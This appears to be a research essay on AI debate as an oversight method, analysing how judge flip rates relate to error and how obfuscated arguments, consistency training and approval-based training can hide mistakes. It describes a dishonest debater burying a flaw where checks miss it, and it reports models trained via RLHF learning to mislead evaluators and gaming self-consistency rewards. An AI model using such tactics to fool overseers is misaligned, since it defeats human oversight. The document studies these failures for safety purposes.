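2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on 18% of questions when their errors are independent, on 10% when the correlation between their errors is 0.44, and never when it is 1. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate only at one particular correlation. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 were wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so two of them would disagree on about 6.5% of pairs on average. That is fairly close to the error rate, but nobody could have known this without using an answer key to measure the correlation.

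Reruns of a single judge can understate error by much more. The decision model Tev1 4B never changed its decision on a repeat but often disagreed with the dataset's labels.

### From single models to debates

Debate experiments rarely report both how often verdicts conflict and how often they are wrong. Carro and colleagues come close, and in their results disagreement did not track accuracy. Debate made the paired judges more accurate but barely changed how often they disagreed. However, the researchers prompted judges who deliberated together to use only their assigned belief and the arguments, not their general knowledge, so judges with no assigned belief might behave differently.

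*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* has much of the design needed to study consistency. Each pair of models argued both sides of 145 questions, and in simultaneous debates the judge read the arguments in both orders. But the questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no known answers, so the researchers could not check whether conflicting verdicts coincided with errors.

In consultancy, one signal of inconsistency, how often the judge agrees with the consultant, tracked error in one set of experiments but not in another. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training made the judge's agreement rate look balanced without improving the judge's accuracy.

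A judge may also behave differently when it reads a debate than when it works alone. Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges checked a solution for themselves. In the two pairings where adding a critic did not help, this rate fell by tens of percentage points once the transcript included the critic's argument. The judges summarised the criticism as testimony instead of checking it. A test of how consistently such a judge evaluates solutions alone might therefore be a poor predictor of its errors in debate.

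Persuasion makes the gap wider. In *Jagged Judges*, the nine models changed only 2–9% of their verdicts on average when researchers repeated the question, added irrelevant text or changed the order of the arguments. When another model argued against their verdicts for up to ten turns, they changed 62–91% of them, depending on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge without pressure, at 2%, but the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure, at 44%. The researchers chose borderline items, which inflated the effect of mild pressure, but the persuader did about as well on one unfiltered set. The persuader had no opponent, though, and having one might have protected the judges.

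Rewarding debaters for persuasion could even reverse the link between flips and errors. A false argument that nearly always fools the judge causes fewer flips than a poorly argued debate that the judge usually gets right. An auditor who checked the least consistent verdicts first would then start with those more likely to be correct, and so would one who used semantic entropy to choose.

The debaters' consistent errors could add to the problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models win more often when they defend what they already believe. If two copies of a model share a misconception, the copy assigned the true answer has to argue against its own belief, and the judge may keep choosing the false answer.

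Researchers could test this with debaters from several stages of training, on questions with known answers. At each stage, they would run each debate several times and measure how well flips in the verdict separate wrong verdicts from right ones. If flips become less accurate at this as the debaters become more persuasive, results from single models make debate look better than it is.

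## When does an obfuscated argument leave no trace?

A debater can fool a judge consistently, even without being especially persuasive, by hiding one flaw in an argument that has more steps than its opponent has time to check. How often this works and whether an auditor would notice depend mostly on the number of steps.

### One flawed step

Suppose a debater supports a false answer with n steps, exactly one of which is flawed. The opponent can check k steps, chosen at random, and the judge accepts the argument unless the opponent points out the flaw. The opponent finds it with probability k/n, so the false answer wins with probability

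1 − k/n

Two runs of the debate give different verdicts when the opponent finds the flaw in one and misses it in the other. The flip rate is therefore

2(k/n)(1 − k/n)

The table gives the results for an opponent who can check two steps.

| Steps in the argument | Error rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 44% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 32% |
| 20 | 90% | 18% |
| 100 | 98% | 3.9% |
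| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.4% |

With 100 steps, the judge is wrong 98% of the time, but only 3.9% of pairs of runs disagree. Pairs of runs disagree just as often when a judge is wrong 2% of the time.

As an argument gets longer, the flip rate rises until the argument has twice as many steps as the opponent can check, then falls. An auditor who started watching at the peak would see the verdicts become steadily more consistent as the debater learned to write longer arguments, even though the error rate was climbing from 50% towards 100%. Letting the opponent check more steps moves the peak to longer arguments but doesn't remove it. The splitting method that Barnes and Christiano described turns one claim into 1,024 steps in ten rounds, so the opponent would have to check 512 of them to win half the time.

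The few flips that remain are still useful, because in this model the opponent wins only by finding a real flaw. A single loss therefore proves the argument unsound, however often it has won. A majority vote over several runs would discard that evidence. An auditor who looked for a single loss instead would need 149 runs of the 100-step debate to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Does the answer have the advantage, or the debater?

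If any debater can write a 100-step argument for the false answer with one flawed step, and any opponent can check only two steps, the false answer wins 98% of the time. With a side swap, the false answer wins both debates on 96% of questions, and the same debater wins both on only 3.9%. When the same debater wins both, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the swap proves an error rate of only about 2%, although the true rate is 98%.

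If instead only debater X can write such arguments and Y's false arguments always fail, X wins 98% of its debates for the false answer and all of its debates for the true one. X therefore wins from both sides on 98% of questions, which proves an error rate of at least 49%. The true rate is exactly 49%, because the judge is wrong in 98% of debates where X defends the false answer and in none where Y does.

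Mixed cases fall in between. If both debaters can write 100-step arguments, but X can check 50 steps and Y can check only two, one debater wins from both sides on half the questions. This proves an error rate of at least 25%, but the true rate is 74%.

In self-play, both copies are equally good at writing and checking arguments, so any advantage from obfuscation stays with the same answer when they swap sides. An auditor could instead pit the trained model against a version from before it learned to obfuscate. A side swap would then show the trained model winning with either answer.

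Adding judges doesn't help if they all read the same transcript. Either the opponent has pointed out the flaw or it hasn't, so in this model the judges always agree, and 98% of the time they are all wrong. If each judge reads a separate debate, any two of them agree 96.1% of the time. Estimating the error rate from three such judges, as in the earlier example, gives two solutions, 2% and 98%. If we make the usual assumption that judges do better than chance, we choose 2%, when the true rate is 98%.

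A panel is more useful if the judges check steps for themselves. If ten judges each check five of the 100 steps at random, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. That judge will probably be the only one who finds it, so the auditor has to read the dissent instead of counting votes.

### Two arguments that nobody can refute

Besides attacking the obfuscated argument, the honest debater may need to make a long argument of its own. The dishonest debater can't refute that argument because it contains no flaw, so the judge has two unrefuted arguments for opposite answers.

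What an auditor sees depends now on how the judge breaks the tie. The table shows how often the verdict changes under four tie-breaking rules. In the last column, the debaters swap answers, but each answer keeps its place in the speaking order.

| The judge picks | Judge rereads the transcript | Speaking order swapped | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whoever speaks first | 0% | 100% | 0% |
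| Debater X, for its style | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The answer that seemed likelier beforehand | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the first three rules, the judge is wrong half the time on average, and at least one of the tests detects this. Under the last rule, the error rate depends entirely on how accurate the judge's first impressions were, and the tests give no information about that. The debate has no effect on this judge's verdict, so on hard questions with surprising answers, the judge could be wrong almost every time.

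### Where the model may be wrong

An experienced opponent would probably check suspicious steps instead of choosing at random. Suppose it learns to pick out ten suspicious steps from the 100, and the flaw is among them 80% of the time. If it checks two of those ten, it finds the flaw in 16% of debates instead of 2%. The error rate falls from 98% to 84%, and the flip rate rises from 3.9% to 27%. So more flips can mean that the opponent is improving. But if the debaters train together, the dishonest one may learn to put its weakest steps where the opponent doesn't check.

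The model also assumes a single flaw. Some conclusions are wrong only if many steps are wrong, and these are much easier to check. If a false conclusion requires at least 20 flaws in 100 steps, ten random checks will find at least one about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a single flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that supervisors can trust an argument only if it is short enough, or robust enough in this way, for random checks to expose a flaw. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

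A more cautious judge might require more than the lack of a refutation before accepting an argument, but would then also reject sound arguments. When Barnes and Christiano tried writing out an honest argument for a physics answer, they had written about 30 steps with less than half of it done. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Even at 99% per step, a judge who treats the doubts as independent would be only 55% confident in a 60-step argument, and at 98% per step, only 30%. A judge who rejects every argument below 50% stops obfuscated lies but consistently gets the answer wrong when the truth needs a long argument, so these errors also cause few flips.

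We also don't know how often debaters can produce such arguments. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the method for building them might not work for every false claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. For example, mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, so they may know where to look for the flaw in a long proof.

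### Cross-examining copies of a debater

An auditor might make obfuscation visible by changing the rules of the debate. The first attempt was cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues designed to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. In one of their physics debates, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it includes the air, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument their opponent attacked.

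Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't pick whichever meaning is safer. The opponent can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copies consistently give the same meaning, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. If they don't, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. If a copy gives one meaning 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, ten answers will include both 89% of the time.

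Cross-examination is like a rerun, but it checks the debater's consistency instead of the judge's. It works well when a debater gives inconsistent answers. In theory, it lets debate settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, but that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

An obfuscated argument can pass consistency checks because the debater doesn't have to change its answers. The debater can define every word, commit to all 100 steps of the argument in advance, and have every copy of itself give the same answers. One step is still false, but no two answers contradict each other, and the debater may not know which step it is.

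Barnes and Christiano also let debaters attach probabilities to their claims, which turned out to be a more promising way to deal with hidden flaws. Suppose the honest debater accurately gives a step a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead proposed scoring the debaters by how much probability they gave to the truth. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater still beats its opponent by 0.02 points in the 98% of debates where the step is true, but it loses by 5.3 points when the step is false, so on average it scores 0.09 points less than its opponent.

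### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, developed a protocol in which the opponent never has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and argues for its answer. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. It starts by giving a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its own answer. Each round then goes as follows:

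1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and together the answers imply a result for the current claim. If this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
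5. The prover picks one subclaim to debate in the next round.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes grow each round so that one proven mistake at the end outweighs all earlier gains and losses.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim once, into 100 subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can treat the claim as false and give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, since exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that 99% is too low. In 99 debates out of 100, the human finds the subclaim true and the prover gains 0.01. In the other one it loses 0.99, so its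 average gain is zero, even though an argument like this nearly always won in the n-step model.

### Stability, and what it excludes

A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true claim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the prover's argument to be stable. To define this, start with the true answers to the subclaims and change some of them at random, in such a way that each answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, whatever ε is, the conclusion changes with probability at most

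ρε

An argument is more robust when ρ is lower. When a conclusion depends on all 100 steps, changing one random answer reverses it. Each answer changes with probability 1/100, but the conclusion changes every time, so ρ must be at least 100. When a conclusion requires only a majority of the evidence and two thirds supports it, ρ is 4.

The stakes depend on ρ, which the designers set in advance. If ρ is 4 and there is one split, an honest prover facing an honest estimator earns 1/16, or about 0.06. Suppose two thirds of 99 papers support a true claim, and the estimator denies it. To stay consistent, the estimator must understate the probability of at least one supporting paper by about a quarter. The prover picks that paper and gains about 0.25, more than it lost from the estimator's first lie.

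Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of splits, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to

(share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + a small error

The prover has to answer nearly every question correctly to earn the full amount against such an estimator, even if its false arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

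The prover can earn less for a true argument that is not stable. If a true claim needs all 100 steps, a lying estimator can again say that exactly one is false, and be off by only 0.01 on each. The prover then earns 0.01 in every debate instead of 0.06. With the false claim, it earned 0.01 in 99% of debates, so a single debate will rarely show which claim was true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback and describe the protocol as erring on the side of safety. The prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, but some true answers may have none. For mathematics, where every step of a proof has to hold, they suggest having the debaters write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

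Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that supervisors could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded. This would give an auditor an upper limit on the error rate that can be well below 50%, which counting flips can't provide. If the maximum average reward is 0.0625 and the prover earns 0.05, it must answer at least 80% of questions correctly, ignoring the small error term. But the limit holds only if the estimator is nearly as good as it could be. A dishonest prover can earn just as much against a poor estimator, and an auditor can't tell from the rewards alone which is happening.

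A good estimator may be hard to find. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities towards the true answers. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing those answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would produce one. The estimator's size also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims per round, the bound on its size includes a factor of about a billion.

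### Replies and follow-up work

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the protocol in plainer terms, and Barnes replied in the comments. Barnes was impressed by the theory but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes argued that the difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a protocol that rejects both does not solve the original physics examples. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in those experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

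Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with similar knowledge. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. That advantage comes from the debater rather than the answer, so swapping sides might reveal it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. The prover can collect several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and take the majority. If each of 11 pieces is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if all 11 rely on one source that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong just as often, and adding more pieces that rely on it doesn't help. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*,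 a forum post about the 2025 version of the protocol, notes that checking the pieces one at a time would not reveal the shared source, because each piece is right 90% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already listed the problem as open.

The 2025 version of the theory defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the mistake. The definition above comes from the revised version of July 2026.

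*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later paper by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, describes a protocol in which a debater loses for relying on a fragile argument. Before picking a subclaim at random, the opponent measures fragility by a number equivalent to ρ, which must stay within an agreed limit. The calculation uses only the structure of the argument and the debater's stated answers, so the opponent doesn't need to know which step is false. An auditor could therefore spot a potentially obfuscated argument by its structure, even if there were no sign of it in the verdicts. The same check would also flag sound arguments in which every step has to hold.

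Li and colleagues' protocol guarantees that the opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. With ρ at 4 and three levels, a dishonest debater loses each run with probability at least 1/64. It could therefore win more than 98% of runs, with a flip rate of only 3%, even though the protocol provably works. The protocol works because it repeats the debate and treats a single loss as decisive. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of at least one loss.

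In theory, an honest debater never loses under this protocol. But if a real debater made a losing mistake in 1% of runs, it would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 runs. Someone would have to read each debate it lost to see whether the opponent had found a real flaw or the debater had argued badly.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used prover-estimator debate to train small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with stronger models in place of the human judge. The estimators did not become reliably better at judging subclaims, and the smallest was right only about 60% of the time. The smallest prover barely changed during training and usually earned a negative reward. In a sample debate, its subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave each a probability close to 50%.

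Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because a model may not be able to learn from incentives that work in theory. The evidence for this is weak, since they also list model size and shallow debates as likely causes. They did not test arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard the protocol is to train than of whether it stops obfuscation. Their estimator also learned from a stronger model's verdict on each subclaim, and no such model would be available for the questions that debate is meant for.

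## What happens when systems are trained to be consistent?

A developer whose judge often contradicts itself may want to train it to be consistent. This is easy because rewarding matching verdicts doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But training can remove a contradiction either by correcting the wrong verdict or by making both verdicts wrong, so consistency may stop being evidence of accuracy once developers reward it.

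### Two ways to remove a flip

Suppose a judge runs twice on each question and earns a reward of 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. If its chance of error on a question is p, its average reward is

1 − 2p(1 − p)

The reward is highest when p is 0 or 1 and lowest when p is 0.5. Training that raises the reward in small steps will therefore lower p if it starts below 0.5 and raise it if it starts above.

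Suppose a judge has an error rate of 40% on one question and 60% on another, which gives a flip rate of 48% on both. Training brings both flip rates to zero, and the judge is now always right on the first question and always wrong on the second.

If 70 of 100 questions are like the first and 30 are like the second, the overall error rate falls from 46% to 30%. If 30 are like the first and 70 are like the second, it rises from 54% to 70%. The flip rate falls from 48% to zero in both cases. Before training, a flip rate of 48% meant that the error rate was between 40% and 60%, assuming independent runs. After training, a flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate.

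The same thing happens when a model is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated that with two possible answers and three samples per question, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of one of the answers. This update always favours the more common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that if the majority answer stays the same during training, the model ends up giving that answer every time, whether or not it is right.

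He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own output. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Even so, this kind of training can work well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter maths model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. They trained it on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

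The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400–600 training steps, at 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with a few incoherent words followed by the number 1, which earns the full reward because all 32 answers match.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same collapse on science questions, where a smaller model gave 0 as its final answer to different problems. In one example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0.

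He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, and accuracy rose and then fell with every one. Better settings only delayed the fall. The number of training problems mattered more, since training was stable on 128 or fewer but collapsed on 512 or more.

The two-run example can't explain this because it treats each question separately. Ding attributes it to the questions sharing the model's parameters. If a parameter makes one answer likelier on every question, then every question contributes to that parameter's updates. With N questions, the model settles on an answer to each one at a speed proportional to 1/N, but the shared bias doesn't grow any more slowly. A larger set therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In a small network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction and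 caused it again by putting it back.

### When wrong rewards cancel out

Shared parameters can also help. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a model to match its own majority answers and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems at the start. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce.

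Their explanation is that each training step combines updates from many problems. Correct rewards tend to push the model in a common direction, while mistaken ones push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards and compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the correct one, on a scale from 1 (same) to −1 (opposite). Reversing 20% of rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing 20% according to response length reduced it to 0.29, and reversing 31% that way made it slightly negative.

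This suggests that rewarding a debate judge for consistency would be most dangerous when the judge's errors have a common cause. If a judge tends to believe whichever debater sounds more confident, its mistakes will favor the more confident-sounding debater on every question, and training could strengthen the habit.

Wilson and colleagues also compared measuring agreement with rewarding it. They trained two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for matching the majority and the other for correct answers. Agreement stayed 9–10 percentage points above accuracy in the copy rewarded for correctness, but the gap grew from 9 points to 15 in the copy rewarded for agreement. The runs were short, and accuracy on the training problems was nearly the same in both copies for the first 15 steps, so the gap began to widen before any collapse in accuracy was visible.

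### Avoiding the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to keep training stable without using correct answers. One was to take the majority answers from the original model and never update them, so that the model could not increase its reward by changing the majority answer. The other was to train only on the one-third of DAPO problems where the original model's answers were most consistent. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question as well as the originals. Its majority answers stayed about equally accurate throughout training, while those from plain majority voting became much less accurate.

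But stable training can still leave a model consistently wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps of training on them, the majority answer was wrong on all 32. The model also agreed with itself almost every time, so an observer who saw only those problems would have found almost no flips. The model did not collapse generally, and its accuracy on other maths tests improved.

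A reward that didn't depend on agreement worked better for He and colleagues. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check, and the model checked its own solutions. The checks became less accurate around step 200 as the model learned to exploit them, but then recovered, and accuracy kept improving. Debate is similarly supposed to work because the judge finds it easier to check an argument than to answer the question, but obfuscated arguments remove that advantage.

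### Consistency does not single out the truth

Researchers had run into a related problem when they tried to find out what a model knows from its internal activations. A method called contrast-consistent search takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then trains a small classifier to read the model's activations and give each copy a probability of being true. If these probabilities are a and b, the classifier's penalty is

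(a − (1 − b))² + min(a, b)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reduce the penalty to zero. For example, a classifier could set a to 1 and b to 0 when a question has an even number of words, and set a to 0 and b to 1 otherwise. The penalty would be zero for every question, although the classifier would have learned nothing about cats or mammals.

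The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which classifiers training produces. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the classifiers separated Banana from Shed perfectly. When they instead added the opinion of a character called Alice, the classifiers mostly learned to detect her opinion.

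A debate judge can pass consistency checks in the same way. If it always picks the longer of the two answers, its verdict stays the same when the debate is rerun, when the order changes and when the debaters swap sides. Any other fixed rule for choosing between the answers would also pass, including rules that have nothing to do with truth.

### When coherence recovers good labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to this problem by asking for more than a lack of contradictions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole set of claims as true or false and searches for the labels with the highest score:

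α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α balances the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the other labels, which should happen if the labels all follow one concept that the model understands.

Models trained on these labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones, scoring 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% against 78.1% on checking maths solutions. They scored 68.0% at picking the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from people. Contrast-consistent search scored only 63% on TruthfulQA.

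Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can recover only concepts that already stand out to the model, and the researchers say that people still need to check whether the model has learned the intended one. Without the ban on contradictions, the search on chatbot replies almost always gave every claim the same label, much like the model that answered 1 to everything.

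*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) counts debate among the methods that train a model to be coherent, and attributes their success to what the model learned from its original training text. If this is right, coherence only helps to extract the information about truth that came from that text. It gives no reason to trust the labels on questions where the text left the model with a mistaken view.

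In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, including a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, on harder data. In one test, political statements varied in both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods sorted them by leaning even when prompted to judge accuracy. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were correct, and when some claims had no right answer. None was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining several predictors helped only partly.

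### Training for approval

Debate training normally rewards a debater for winning the judge's approval, which can make errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to assess each answer or ten minutes to assess each program.

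| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue for false answers without contradicting itself, so someone checking its arguments for inconsistencies would have found fewer.

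The models had no opponent, so this setup is closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent may change the result, and Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters trained by self-play.

### Selecting instead of training

Developers can also weaken a signal by using it to choose a judge, even if it is never part of the reward. Suppose they have ten judges and keep the one whose verdicts flip least. Nine of the judges have a 10% chance of error on every question, so their flip rate is 18%. The tenth always picks the longer answer, which is wrong on 40% of questions, but it never flips, so the developers keep it. Something similar could have happened with the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, where the judge with the most repeatable verdicts was also the one most affected by the order of the answers.

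Selection is usually a weaker pressure than training, because it can only choose among the systems developers already have, while training can keep pushing one system towards a perfect score. But the pressure from selection builds up if developers repeatedly keep the most consistent version and train new ones from it. Selection is also easier to overlook, because a team could truthfully say that it never trained on flip rates even though it had used them to choose the judge, the prompt and when to stop training.

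### What a withheld check preserves

One precaution is to keep some checks out of training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point, so fewer than 200 problems were enough to avoid the collapse. Debate auditors don't have correct answers to the questions they care about most. They could use easier questions instead, but accuracy on the hard ones might peak at a different time.

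Developers can withhold a consistency check from training without knowing the correct answers. For example, they could reward a judge for giving the same verdict on reruns, but not for giving the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. A judge that learns always to pick the first answer would earn the full reward but fail the order swap on every question, while a judge that learns to pick the longer answer would pass both checks.

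A withheld check is of little use if it has the same weaknesses as the reward. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, the human evaluators took no part in the reinforcement learning, but the trained models still fooled them. The programming reward was based on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators, so programs that earned the reward tended to satisfy people too. The researchers had to run the full set of tests, about 34 per problem, to find out that the programs had hardly improved.

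Withheld checks also lose their value if developers repeatedly use them to decide what to keep. Suppose a check catches 90% of bad judges, and a team tests up to 20 bad judges, stopping when one passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The team would need another check that wasn't used in the selection to find out whether the judge it kept was any good.

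## What error rate could an auditor report from these checks alone?

Suppose an auditor tests a judge that nobody has trained or selected for consistency. Two debaters argue each of 400 questions twice, swapping sides for the second debate. On 300 questions, the same answer wins both debates. On the other 100, the same debater wins both, which means the judge chose opposite answers. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those 100 questions is wrong, so at least 100 of the 800 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 12.5%.

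Let m be the number of questions on which the false answer won both debates. Each of these adds two errors, so the error rate is

(100 + 2m)/800

This is 12.5% if m is 0, 17.5% if m is 20, and 87.5% if m is 300. The auditor would see the same results in all three cases.

### Would more questions help?

The minimum of 12.5% is certain for these 800 verdicts. To extend it to other questions of the same kind, the auditor has to allow for luck in which questions came up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to do this for tests of language models, by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a share s of n questions has some property, the standard error is

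√(s(1 − s)/n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With s at 0.25 and n at 400, the interval runs from 20.8% to 29.2%. The minimum error rate is half of s, so it could be as low as 10.4%, and the maximum could be as high as 89.6%.

With 40,000 questions and the same results, the error rate would be between 12.3% and 87.7%. A hundred times as many debates would barely narrow the range, because nearly all of its width comes from not knowing m.

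The two debates on a question share its difficulty and its evidence, so their verdicts are not independent, and the auditor should not set n to 800, the number of debates. If m is 150, half of all verdicts are wrong. Treating the verdicts as independent would give that error rate a margin of 3.5 percentage points, but the correct margin, calculated from each question's average, is 4.2. If the same answer won both debates on every question, the second debate would add no information about the error rate, and the auditor would effectively have 400 observations.

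Questions can also come in groups, such as several about one story. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. An auditor can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole groups, as in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. In a debate audit, this would keep both debates on a question together.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals like the one above when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if an auditor tried 40 questions and neither debater won from both sides on any of them, the formula would give an interval of zero width. But even if the true share were 7%, the auditor would see no such wins in 40 questions about one time in 18.

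### Accepting only stable answers

The auditor could recommend using only the 300 answers that won both debates. If m of these answers are wrong, their error rate is m/300, which is 0% if m is 0, 6.7% if m is 20, and 100% if m is 300. Swapping sides doesn't narrow this range.

Discarding the other 100 questions can still help. With one debate per question, about 50 of the verdicts on them would be wrong and 50 right. Discarding them lowers the error rate if more than half of the stable answers are right, meaning m is below 150. With m at 20, the error rate falls from 17.5% to 6.7%, but with m at 200 it rises from 62.5% to 66.7%. In either case, a quarter of the questions go unanswered, probably including many of the hard ones that people wanted debate for.

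In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested a similar policy on AI models that answered questions alone. Four models from different companies each answered once, and Liu measured their accuracy when all four agreed.

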